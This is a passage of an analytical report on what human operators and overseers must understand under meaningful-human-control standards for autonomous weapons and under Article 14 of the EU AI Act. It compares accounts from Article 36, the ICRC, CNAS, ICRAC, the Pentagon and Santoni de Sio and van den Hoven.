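# Meaningful Human Control and Legal Duties of Human Oversight: What the Human Must Understand

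## Why rules on human control require understanding, and of what

A comprehension requirement is a rule that permits the use of an automated system only if some person understands a specified thing about it. Such rules appear in the international debate over autonomous weapons and in laws on civilian software, above all the European Union's AI Act. A hypothetical bank with two loan officers shows why a legislator would want one. A program scores every application, and an officer must approve each refusal before it goes out. One officer knows nothing about the program and approves several hundred refusals a week. Her colleague knows that it marks down people who have recently arrived from abroad, because it treats an empty credit history as a bad one, so he pulls those files and reads them himself. A human signs off each refusal in both cases, but only the colleague has any basis for approving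 some refusals and not others.

The uninformed officer has control in name only. In the weapons debate, the proposed remedy is *meaningful human control*, which means that people must have more than nominal control over each use of force. The corresponding term in the AI Act is *human oversight*, the subject of Article 14. Neither term specifies what the person must know.

### Weapons that select their own targets

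A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that can identify, select and engage targets without intervention by a human operator. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes how such weapons work. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape or speed, and it strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activated it has not chosen the particular object and will probably not know which one it will strike, or exactly when and where. This process does not require artificial intelligence. Landmines fit the ICRC's definition, as do some loitering munitions, which are drones that hover and then destroy themselves on impact.

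People often sort weapons by where the human stands in relation to a "loop" of selecting and engaging targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, gives the American military's version:

- With a human *in the loop*, the weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Some guided missiles that find their own way to the target after launch belong here.
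- With a human *on the loop*, the weapon can select targets itself, but an operator monitors it and can halt an engagement.
- With a human *out of the loop*, the weapon, once active, selects and engages targets with no further intervention.

These labels record when a person can act, but not what the person knows. An operator in the loop who confirms coloured boxes on a screen may understand less than a commander who releases an out-of-the-loop weapon after months of testing it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which need not mean manual control. It also requires training so that operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions.

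States have debated these weapons mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Its members agreed in 2013 to take up the subject, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has continued the work since 2017. The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 states parties can block a decision. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The GGE will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding.

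### Three judgements before an attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already obliges anyone who plans an attack to make three judgements, and the case for requiring human understanding in war rests largely on them.

*Distinction* means telling lawful targets (combatants and military objectives) from civilians and civilian objects, which an attacker may not strike. Wounded and surrendering soldiers are protected too. Whether someone or something is a lawful target can change within seconds. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier laying down a weapon and raising his hands, whose movements may look much the same on a sensor as those of a soldier preparing to fire. A civilian vehicle that the enemy requisitions to carry troops to the front is a lawful target only while that use lasts.

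*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The test is based on what the attacker can reasonably foresee at the time. The harm depends on who will be near the target when it is attacked, and the advantage depends on how much military value its destruction will have by then.

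*Precautions in attack* are practical steps that help make the other two judgements correct. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that codifies these duties, addresses some of them to those who "plan or decide upon" an attack.

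The ICRC argues that because the law binds people, a person must determine whether an attack is lawful. Once an autonomous weapon is active, no person chooses the target. The commander must therefore determine at activation whether every strike that could follow would be lawful, across the whole area and period of operation, allowing for changes he can reasonably foresee. This requires him to predict what the weapon will do, so he has to know how its sensors work, what its target profile contains, and how darkness, weather or enemy deception might affect it. The ICRC calls using the weapon without this knowledge "blind firing". The paper draws a comparison with guided munitions, where someone who does not know whether a bomb steers by satellite signal or by laser cannot tell whether a smoke screen will send it off course.

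The argument is strong for a weapon that nobody can recall, but less clear-cut for one under live supervision, because an operator who can cancel a strike can still make some of the judgement after activation. The ICRC treats each attack as beginning when the weapon is activated, though it acknowledges that views differ. Even so, the supervising operator would need much of the same knowledge to recognise a bad strike before it lands.

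An attack can be unlawful even when its effects are predictable. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an incident two years earlier near Bakhmut in Ukraine, in which a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants. A Ukrainian drone maker said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". However confident that prediction is, whether an attack based on it is lawful depends on who else might be in the area and whether anyone there is wounded or trying to surrender.

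### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

The AI Act governs civilian uses and exempts systems that serve only military purposes. Its main duties apply to *high-risk AI systems*, a category that includes systems for recruitment and for scoring individuals' credit. The *provider* is the party that develops such a system and places it on the market, and the *deployer* is the party that uses it. If a software firm sells a scoring program to a bank, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The loan officer is neither provider nor deployer, but a person to whom the bank has assigned a task.

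This division creates a difficulty that a commander with his own testing range may not have, because the officer needs to know where the program fails and the firm that tested it holds that knowledge. Article 14 therefore starts with the provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The system must also reach the deployer in a form that its overseers can understand.

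### Four things a person might understand

"Understanding the system" can mean at least four things, and similarly worded rules may require different ones. The details in the table are invented.

| What the person understands | A loitering munition | A credit-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| **System understanding**: what the system can and cannot do, and in which conditions it fails | After dark its infrared sensor confuses warm lorries with armoured vehicles | It misjudges applicants who have less than a year of credit history |
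| **Output understanding**: what one particular result means and how far to rely on it | The box on the screen marks a partial match with the target profile, which is weaker than a confirmed enemy vehicle | A score of 580 means that about one in eight past applicants with that score defaulted |
| **Effect understanding**: what will happen if the system acts or someone follows its output | Over this road, in the next half hour, it could strike a lorry carrying civilians | Any score under 600 leads the bank to refuse the loan and also to cut the applicant's overdraft |
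| **Reason understanding**: why the system produced this result and not another | It selected this vehicle because of the heat of the engine and the length of the hull | Two late payments lowered the score; income made no difference |

A person can have any one of these without the others. A statistician who has tested the scoring program on a hundred thousand old files may know which applicants it misjudges but not why it gave this one 580. An officer with a printed explanation citing two late payments knows the reason for one result but not how often the program is wrong about such people. He may also read the score correctly without knowing about the overdraft.

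A commander can foresee a weapon's effects without knowing the reasons for its behaviour, and this matters for the design of rules. For example, a commander who releases a loitering munition for twenty minutes over a stretch of sea that holds only enemy warships can foresee what kind of thing it will hit without knowing how it classifies ships, because he knows that nothing else is there. The ICRC relies on the same point when it says that commanders can assess all possible strikes in advance only under strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings. It also proposes to prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently "understand, predict and explain". The argument about blind firing supports only a requirement to predict, because a commander who could foresee every strike would not be firing blind even if he could explain none of them. The word "explain" might suggest that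 users must also know the weapon's reasons, which would go beyond that argument.

The four support one another in practice. The ICRC wants a commander to know about sensors and target profiles. This is system understanding, and the commander needs it to anticipate effects. It presupposes that somebody can say where the system begins and ends, which is getting harder. Aurel Sari's blog post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines the description of a LAWS that the GGE adopted in September 2026, which covers weapons and technological components "operating together". In a network, one sensor may find the target today and another tomorrow. Sari concludes that it may not be possible to determine in advance which combination counts as the weapon. A commander would then have to know the failure conditions of a system whose parts change from strike to strike.

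### What the requirement is for

The kind of understanding a rule should require depends on the rule's purpose. In the law of war, the main purpose is *lawful decision*. The law requires a person to judge whether an attack is proportionate, and a person who cannot foresee the attack's effects cannot make that judgement. Article 14 of the EU AI Act has another purpose, *prevention of harm*, and says that oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If informed overseers turned out to catch no more errors than uninformed ones, a requirement of understanding based only on prevention would no longer be justified, but the commander would still have a duty to judge proportionality.

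A comprehension requirement can also keep *someone answerable*. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft on which the experts had found provisional consensus, includes the principle that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Some person or state must then bear it, but it is hard to blame an operator for a result she could not have foreseen. Requiring her to learn the system beforehand removes that excuse, though it can be unfair, since a day's training may expose her to blame without giving her much power over what happens.

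Another reason to require understanding is *respect for the person affected*. An applicant whom the bank turns down may reasonably think that somebody should have considered her case and be able to explain the decision. Reason understanding answers that complaint, but a more accurate score does not. A similar objection can be made on behalf of a soldier killed by an autonomous weapon, that nobody weighed whether to kill him in particular. The ICRC treats the loss of human judgement over life and death as an ethical concern as well as a legal one.

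### Overseers and approvers

Both loan officers were *approvers*, because the program's proposal took effect only with their consent. An *overseer* monitors a system and can disregard, override or stop it, but the system carries on unless she steps in. If she falls asleep, all the refusals go out, whereas an approver's would wait until he woke. A human in the loop of a weapon is normally an approver, and a human on the loop is an overseer. When humans are out of the loop, nobody fills either role after launch, so the commander must already have whatever understanding the rules demand when activating the weapon.

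Article 14 provides for both. Its general duty concerns overseers, and it adds an approval rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Under that rule, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Lawmakers can lift the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

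Overseers and approvers need to know different things. An overseer who monitors thousands of results cannot examine each one, so she most needs to know when the system is likely to fail, so that she can check those cases. An approver deciding a single case needs to know what the result means and perhaps why the system produced it.

Either way, the person must sometimes be able to tell that the system is wrong. The informed officer in the bank could do this because he knew something about newcomers that the program missed. But a better program might predict default more accurately than he does, even for newcomers, and his corrections would then mostly replace right answers with wrong ones. The US government made a related argument about weapons in a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, saying that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately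 and with less risk of collateral damage. If systems do become better at their tasks than the people in charge of them, can those people still meet a duty to understand and correct them?

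## Meaningful human control as a standard of informed decision

In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Two years earlier his ministry had written, in a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, that letting such an aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and could be entirely legal. The two statements are consistent only if "human control" means very little. In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36, a British organisation that works for legal limits on weapons, pressed the government on this and asked it to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", a phrase the organisation had coined.

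The paper calls for information, action and accountability. Action means that a person must take a positive step to start the attack, and accountability means that those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result. Only the information requirement covers what people must know. Operators and planners need to know the circumstances in the target area, why any particular object has been suggested as a target, the mission's purpose, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects there.

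Later that year, Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) gave the example that almost everyone in this debate has used since. A person sits at a "fire button" and presses it every time a light comes on, with no other information. The weapon cannot fire without his approval, so he is in the loop, but hardly anyone would say that he controls it, because he has no basis for deciding when to press the button and when not to.

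### How much the commander must know

Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes, the managing partner of Article 36, turned the idea into a fuller scheme for the CCW's expert meeting in April 2016. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), name four elements:

- Predictable, reliable and transparent technology. These are properties of the machine, though transparency is there for the sake of knowledge, since operators must be able to find out what the system is trying to do.
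- Accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use. This is the comprehension requirement proper.
- Timely human action, and the possibility of timely intervention.
- Accountability to a certain standard.

The 2013 list did not require the user to understand the technology. Moyes explains this added requirement in Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016), a background paper for the same meeting. A commander has to know which kinds of object the weapon will treat as targets, including those he does not want it to hit, and whether it carries a heavy explosive with a wide blast or a narrow projectile that throws no fragments. To predict what will happen, he also has to know the place where the weapon will be used. Moyes argues that predictability depends mainly on how a weapon interacts with its surroundings, and that in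 surroundings of equal complexity, a larger area or a longer operation always means less control. A large area of sea may still be easier to understand than a small area of land.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015) tried to determine how much knowledge is enough by looking at weapons that armed forces already use. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, they identified three components of meaningful human control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions. Second, operators have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. Third, designers have built and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its operators, so that people can control it effectively. In a statement to the CCW the following month, CNAS (2015)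 specified that the testing must take place in a realistic operating environment.

How much a person must know therefore depends on the legal judgement they have to make. This is a sensible measure, and it explains why a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range can be in control even though everything he knows about it comes from sensors and computers. Horowitz and Scharre add that no single person needs the complete picture. A pilot who bombs a pre-planned target relies on the lawyers, staff officers and commanders who chose it.

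Moyes accepts that the knowledge may come from many people and systems, but insists that at some point it must "coalesce" so that somebody can make an informed judgement. Suppose an engineer knows that a weapon's heat sensor can mistake a school bus for an armoured vehicle, an intelligence officer knows that buses use a certain road every morning, and the commander who launches the weapon over that road knows neither fact. Each of them may have done a defined job properly. Horowitz and Scharre say that relying on others must not become blind trust, but their three components do not require any one person to know both facts. Moyes's version does, so it is the better comprehension requirement.

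### Time to deliberate

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and other experts, has asked for much more. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey, who chairs the group, requires a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" when starting a specific attack. The commander must also be able to notice and react to changes, have time to deliberate about the target and the likely harm, and have a means of calling the attack off quickly. Sharkey grades weapons by how the person and the program divide the work:

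1. A person deliberates about a particular target before starting any attack. This is the ideal.
2. The program offers several targets and a person chooses among them. Sharkey could accept this if the person really deliberates, though a ranked list tempts people to take whatever stands at the top.
3. The program picks a target and a person must approve it. Sharkey rejects this.
4. The program picks a target and attacks unless a person vetoes it within a short time. He rejects this too, partly because the law presumes in cases of doubt that people and objects are civilian, and here doubt leads to an attack.
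5. The program picks a target and attacks with no human involvement, which he also rejects.

The grading is based on psychology. Fast, automatic thinking suppresses doubt, fills gaps with a plausible story and ignores missing evidence. For example, someone thinking this way may take a man firing a rifle for a fighter and fail to notice the wolf among his goats. Slow, deliberate thinking can correct such mistakes, but it needs time and attention. Sharkey cites an experiment by Mary Cummings on an interface for directing Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators who only approved the computer's recommendations became significantly less accurate when those recommendations were wrong. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output.

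The experiment is a good reason to distrust approval, but it hardly justifies rejecting it in every case. Sharkey accepts an operator choosing targets from a list if she has time to deliberate, and the same condition could make it acceptable for an operator to approve or refuse a single target. More surprisingly, his conditions require the commander to know the target area thoroughly, but none requires her to know how the weapon works.

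Horowitz and Scharre think that the ICRAC standard describes a kind of control that has almost never existed in war. Since at least the catapult, people have attacked without perfect knowledge of the target area and with weapons they could not call back once launched. They argue that a definition ruling out such weapons will not win over states and misses whatever is new about autonomy. Their argument is stronger as a prediction about diplomacy than as a claim about what users ought to know, because long use of a weapon does not prove that its users knew enough. Armies laid anti-personnel mines for decades, for example, but the ICRC notes that states first tried to restrict them and that most then decided, in 1997, that restrictions were not enough and banned them.

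### Predicting a strike and explaining it

The ICRC's 2021 position traces the problems with autonomous weapons to the difficulty of "anticipating and limiting their effects", which it describes as a loss of human control and judgement. On this account, control is mostly understanding the weapon's effects, together with the power to act on that understanding. The ICRC's later position paper on humanitarian law adds the understanding of the system that prediction depends on, listing what a user must know about sensors and target profiles. There the ICRC asks for a "reasonable degree of certainty" and does not expect the user to foresee everything.

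It is less settled whether meaningful human control requires the operator to understand the system's reasons. Article 36 wanted the operator to know why an object "has been suggested as a target". This makes sense when a program proposes targets for her to approve, because she can read the reason and disagree with it. She has no such opportunity once an autonomous weapon is in the air. Roff and Moyes ask only that people be able to question the system about its reasoning "if necessary".

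The ICRC wants users to be able to "explain" a weapon's effects, and its discussion of legal review suggests that the explanation might be for investigations after an attack. A reviewer has to check a new weapon against the duties that apply after an attack as well as those that apply before it. If a weapon destroys a bus, investigators will need to find out why. That is a good reason for a state to keep records and employ engineers who can interpret them, but it does not show that the commander must know the explanation when he activates the weapon.

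### Judgment instead of control

The United States had settled on its own wording before anyone used the term "meaningful human control". The Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), issued that November, required weapons to be designed so that the people using them could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its replacement, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), keeps the phrase. In a department news report at the time, an official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change", and the Congressional Research Service's 2026 briefing still gave the phrase as current policy.

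As quoted in the briefing, the required training teaches operators and commanders the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of a system's autonomy, which is almost exactly what this report means by system understanding. Horowitz and Scharre list other safeguards from the 2012 text, including an interface that trained operators can understand, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and limits on how long a system operates.

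The directive uses the word "judgment" rather than "control". According to the Congressional Research Service, judgment in this sense is broader than manual control and covers how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The distinction has some merit. The man at the fire button controls every shot but judges nothing, so "judgment" describes what is missing more directly than "control" does. A crew that launches a missile it cannot recall, by contrast, may have judged the attack with great care.

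The American wording is weak because it lets a person exercise judgment once, early and from a great distance. For example, a general who approves the rules of engagement for a whole campaign has exercised judgment over the use of force. Article 36 avoids this problem by requiring control over each attack, but the directive has no equivalent requirement. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision missed a chance to clear up old ambiguities, and the Arms Control Association noted that the revision again left "appropriate levels" unexplained.

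| Account | System understanding | Output understanding | Effect understanding | Reason understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36, 2013 | Not in its list | Not in its list | Immediate and longer-term effects in that context | Why an object has come up as a target |
| Roff and Moyes | The technology and the process it will apply | Feedback on whether the system is working within its limits | Follows from knowing the outcome sought and the context | Available if necessary |
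| Horowitz and Scharre | How the weapon behaves and where its limits lie | As much as the judgement of lawfulness takes | As much as the judgement of lawfulness takes | None |
| Sharkey | None | Deliberation on each proposed target | Likely incidental and possible accidental harm | None |
| ICRC | Sensors, target profile, risk of error | Mentioned without detail | Every possible strike | Users must be able to "explain" |
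| Department of Defense | Functioning, capabilities and limitations | An interface that trained operators can follow | Left to the commander's judgment | None |

Every row is based on the assumption that control depends on what somebody knows. Philosophers who define control partly by "tracking", meaning that the system responds to human reasons, do not share that assumption.

### A torpedo, a missile defence and a searching munition

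These differences matter when one applies the standard to actual weapons. Suppose a submarine commander has followed an enemy warship and fires a homing torpedo at it. Nearly everything he knows about the target comes from sonar and computers, and the torpedo steers itself after launch. He meets Horowitz and Scharre's conditions if he has good grounds for believing that the contact is a warship and knows how the torpedo's seeker behaves, for instance that it may turn towards a louder ship nearby. If he cannot call the torpedo back, he fails Sharkey's conditions, however well he knows the surrounding waters. That seems too harsh when the torpedo runs for only a few minutes and no other vessel is within range.

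The ICRC would not class this torpedo as autonomous, since it only locks on to a target that a person has chosen. It would class the torpedo as autonomous if the commander fired it into a stretch of sea to find anything that sounded like a certain type of submarine. The commander would then have to know the target profile and what else in those waters might match it. The ICRC considers a merchant ship unlikely to match, so he could probably still make an informed decision if the search ended soon. States saw the need for such limits as early as 1907, in a Hague convention that forbids torpedoes that remain dangerous after they have missed.

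The crew of a ship with an automatic missile defence has far less time. An incoming missile may leave only seconds to respond, so the crew does not approve each shot. It decides what the system may fire at, switches it on, watches it and can switch it off. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with similar defences on ships, vehicles or bases. On Sharkey's scale, this degree of control is level four at best and therefore unacceptable. Horowitz and Scharre count it as meaningful control, and the ICRC cites human-supervised defences as an example of how armed forces already limit autonomy.

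The more permissive view is plausible, but only because the crew learns what it needs to know beforehand. It has to know which fast-moving objects the system will engage, and that no friendly or civilian aircraft will come near. An overseer who has only a few seconds to decide whether a track on the screen is a missile may well get it wrong, as when American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq war in 2003. If the ship sails from the open ocean into a harbour beneath an airline route, the crew understands the system as well as before, but it no longer knows enough to leave the system on automatic because it can't rule out civilian aircraft nearby.

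The third weapon is a munition that circles over an area for hours and attacks whatever its classifier, a program trained on example images, labels as an armoured vehicle. Article 36 had already analysed a simpler weapon, the sensor-fused munition, which comes down over a small area chosen by the commander and strikes the first object whose heat matches its settings. That object might be a tractor or a school bus. Because the area is small and the time short, the commander can be expected to know what else is there.

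A hypothetical example shows how much depends on that limit. Suppose tests have established that the classifier mistakes a civilian lorry for an armoured vehicle one time in fifty. If two lorries cross the area during a twenty-minute flight, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98², or about 4 per cent. If forty cross during a six-hour flight, it is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent. (This treats the errors as independent. If the classifier tends to make the same mistake with similar lorries, the chance of at least one mistake is lower, but a flight with one mistake is more likely to have several.) The commander understands the system equally well in both cases, but on the long flight he also has to predict traffic for the rest of the day from increasingly old information.

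A learned classifier is harder to understand than a heat threshold because nobody can list all the images it will accept. The commander has to rely on test results that may not fit this road in this weather. The ICRC holds that a weapon whose functioning changes after activation through machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful everywhere. In June the ICRC (2026) said more broadly that AI, particularly non-deterministic AI, "exponentially increases unpredictability". That is too sweeping for a classifier frozen before launch, which always gives the same answer to the same image, although nobody can be sure how it will classify images that weren't tested.

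The six-hour flight over a busy road therefore fails under every account that requires knowledge of effects. The same munition might satisfy them if it flew over a closed military range, or if an operator looked at each target before the strike. The ICRC adds that the duty of precaution may require an attacker to choose another weapon if one is feasible to use and would let a person intervene and spare civilians.

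### Whether "meaningful" is too vague to apply

Critics have said from the start that the phrase "meaningful human control" does not settle what control is required. Horowitz and Scharre warn that without a definition it is a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that only shifts the debate to what "meaningful" means, and that it could produce bad policy if it entered international texts that way. According to *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". It is also unclear what humans must control. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out that it could be weapon systems, their critical functions or individual attacks. A general at headquarters might control a weapon system without controlling individual attacks.

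It is also unclear whether the phrase adds anything to existing law. Horowitz and Scharre report that some people see it as a guide to designing and using weapons that comply with the law of war, while others want a new principle alongside distinction and proportionality. Under such a principle, a weapon that complied with every existing rule could still be illegal because no human meaningfully controlled it.

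Moyes replies that the critics are focusing on the wrong word. He argues that "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" would leave the same question open, and that "meaningful" is only there to show that states must define the control they consider necessary. Article 36 has since called the phrase a "placeholder". This is a fair reply to anyone who prefers the American formula, which has been undefined since 2012.

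Moyes also makes a stronger argument, that existing law is vague on a point that autonomous weapons make important. The law requires a judgement about each attack but does not say how large an attack may be. A strike on a group of armoured vehicles in one valley is plausibly a single attack. If the same vehicles are scattered over a province and one weapon finds and strikes them over several days, calling this a single attack would let the commander make one judgement about dozens of places he knows little about. Telling him to comply with the law does not help, because he already complies under that broad definition. A requirement of control over each attack encourages smaller attacks that a person can assess.

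Vagueness was also useful diplomatically, because states with very different plans for their arsenals could all endorse human control without first agreeing on a definition. Amoroso and Tamburrini report in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that most delegations at the CCW stressed its importance, including many that had not endorsed the phrase itself. The ICRC, which spoke of "human control and judgement" in 2021, put meaningful human control in the headline of its November 2026 statement, *Autonomous weapons*. But this kind of agreement postpones the dispute. When the GGE began writing specific limits, states fought over them one by one. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objected in August that the draft no longer restricted targets to those that are military by nature.

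The placeholder "meaningful" is of little use to a commander, who cannot tell from it whether he may launch a weapon for twenty minutes or for six hours. He can apply Horowitz and Scharre's test of lawfulness or Moyes's trio of outcome, technology and context, but neither specifies how confident he has to be.

### What "functional understanding" leaves out

Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns against these weapons and includes Article 36 as a founding member, used a narrower term on 4 March 2026. It told the GGE that users' "functional understanding" of systems is "a key component of meaningful human control". It made this point while welcoming a paragraph in the draft text on measures that can contribute to such understanding, but it did not define the term.

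The term is naturally read as requiring users to know what the system does and how it behaves, but not necessarily the engineering behind it. This is a reasonable requirement, since a gunner does not need to be able to build the sensor, and a commander who had to follow the inner workings of a learned classifier could never use one. On this reading, the term covers system understanding but not reason understanding, which few of the accounts demand from the user anyway.

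A more serious problem is the lack of any standard for what the user must know. It is unclear whether she must know how often the weapon errs or only that it can, and whether a lecture is enough or somebody has to test her. Without such a standard, an army could satisfy the requirement by giving her a manual and collecting her signature.

The term "functional understanding" also does not cover the place where the weapon will operate. Roff and Moyes warned in 2016 that a predictable and transparent machine is not enough for control, which also depends on the outcome sought and on what the machine will encounter. The campaign mentions functional understanding as one component among several, and supports other parts of the draft. Taken alone, though, the term is almost the reverse of Sharkey's standard, which requires complete knowledge of the target area but none of the weapon. A commander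 who has mastered the weapon's manual has functional understanding, even if he does not know that the school beside the target has reopened.

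## Must someone understand, or must the system respond to human reasons?

Suppose the munition itself detects the pupils in the reopened school and breaks off the attack. The commander still does not know they are there, but the weapon has done what he would have wanted. If control depends only on what somebody knows, he has no more control than if the weapon had failed to detect them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for control, only the second of which concerns what people understand. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do, its possible effects, and that others may hold her responsible for them.

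### From guidance control to tracking and tracing

Both conditions come from a theory about ordinary human actions. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she has *guidance control* over it, which she can have even if earlier causes fully explain what she did. Guidance control concerns the "mechanism" behind the action, the process that led her to act.

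The mechanism that leads a person to act must be moderately responsive to reasons, so that she would recognise strong reasons and act on them in a fairly wide range of circumstances. An agoraphobic man who sees someone in danger on the street may know that he ought to help and still be unable to leave the house. The mechanism must also be the person's own, which means she must believe, on good evidence, that her choices affect the world and that others may judge her morally for them. A brainwashed person may reason well, but through a process that someone else implanted. By contrast, someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on the coin and cannot blame it for the result.

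Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism beyond the person's own mind. When a commander attacks with an autonomous weapon, the process that leads to the strike includes sensors, software and other people as well as the commander's own deliberation. They therefore adapt the conditions of responsiveness to reasons and ownership, which they call tracking and tracing respectively.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the word "tracking" from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Roughly, a belief tracks a fact if the person would hold it if it were true and would not hold it if it were false. A weapon system must track facts, such as whether children are at the target, and its behaviour must also change when the relevant people's reasons change. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, whose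 mercury moves with the temperature but does not respond to humidity. A good record does not prove tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting the snow in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

Philosophers use "tracing" for cases like that of a drunk driver, who could not control the car when it crashed but is responsible because he chose to drink, knowing that he would drive. With a complex machine, responsibility may trace to someone else, for example from a pilot to the designers of a faulty instrument. The tracing condition requires a person who "understands or is in the position to understand" both the system's capabilities and possible effects and that others may legitimately hold her to account for them.

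Tracing is therefore a comprehension requirement. At least one person must have system understanding and effect understanding and be aware of her own responsibility, but she needs neither output understanding nor reason understanding. Tracking is a condition on how the system behaves, and a system can meet it even if its users don't understand how it does so. Under the theory, the system must respond to reasons "demonstrably and verifiably", so somebody needs evidence that it does. But an inspector could get that evidence from tests that the commander never sees.

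### Four cases

The sensor-fused munition, which picks its target by heat, is crude but easy to understand. A commander who knows how it works and accepts responsibility for the strike meets the tracing condition. The munition fails the tracking condition over a road with school buses, because it may hit a bus even if the commander wants to spare it, but it meets the condition over a closed military range. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow people to meet the tracking condition by changing the surroundings instead of the machine, as when planners give driverless cars separate lanes because the cars cannot deal safely with cyclists.

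They also consider a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. In their view, this weapon meets both conditions because it responds to her reasons, bad as they are. A war criminal could then have meaningful control over a munition, while a careless commander who wanted to spare the buses would lack it when using the same munition over the same road. This makes some sense, since the criminal did control her attack and a court should treat her accordingly, but it also means that a system can meet both conditions and still be used for murder.

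An opaque system raises a different difficulty. Imagine a hospital program that sets insulin doses. For years it has kept patients, including unusual ones, within the safe range, but nobody can explain how it arrives at a dose. It tracks the reasons of doctors and patients well. Whether it meets the tracing condition depends on what "understand" means, and Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that the theory leaves this vague on purpose so that it can fit different settings. A pharmacist who has studied the program's record may know how it usually behaves and where it goes wrong, but nothing about its inner logic.

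*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the two conditions to scientific research, takes the strict view that tracing fails if one cannot understand how the behaviour unfolds. Santoni de Sio is more lenient, and in a 2024 work that Kozlovski quotes, he calls explainability neither sufficient nor necessary for dealing with gaps in responsibility. The lenient reading better fits the original wording, which mentions capabilities and effects but not inner workings. If the pharmacist also accepts responsibility for the program's use, she should pass.

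A crew with outdated training can fail even when its equipment works. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a cockpit gauge that always shows 10 per cent more fuel than the tank holds. The gauge tracks the fuel level for a crew that knows about the bias, but not for a new crew that nobody has told. Now suppose that engineers repair the gauge without telling anyone. The old crew goes on correcting for an error that no longer exists, and so underestimates the fuel. Tracking depends on the people and the machine together, so ignorance can break it even though tracking does not itself require anyone to understand. The old crew also lacks the understanding that tracing demands. It might still count as "in the position to understand" if a notice about the repair lay unread in the office, so that standard seems too lenient.

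Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose limits only its programmers understand. The programmers do not feel responsible for how it is used because they expect commanders to make those decisions. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Tracing fails because no single person both appreciates the weapon's limits and knows that she will be answerable for the results.

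The army could fix this by training the commanders. But the condition would also be met if one engineer accepted responsibility, even if the commander went on overestimating the weapon. This is a weakness because the engineer cannot know that a school has reopened beside the target. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that operators have a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make such checks feasible. But tracing requires only one suitable person somewhere along the chain, whereas Moyes wanted the knowledge brought together where someone judges the attack.

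### The responsibility gap

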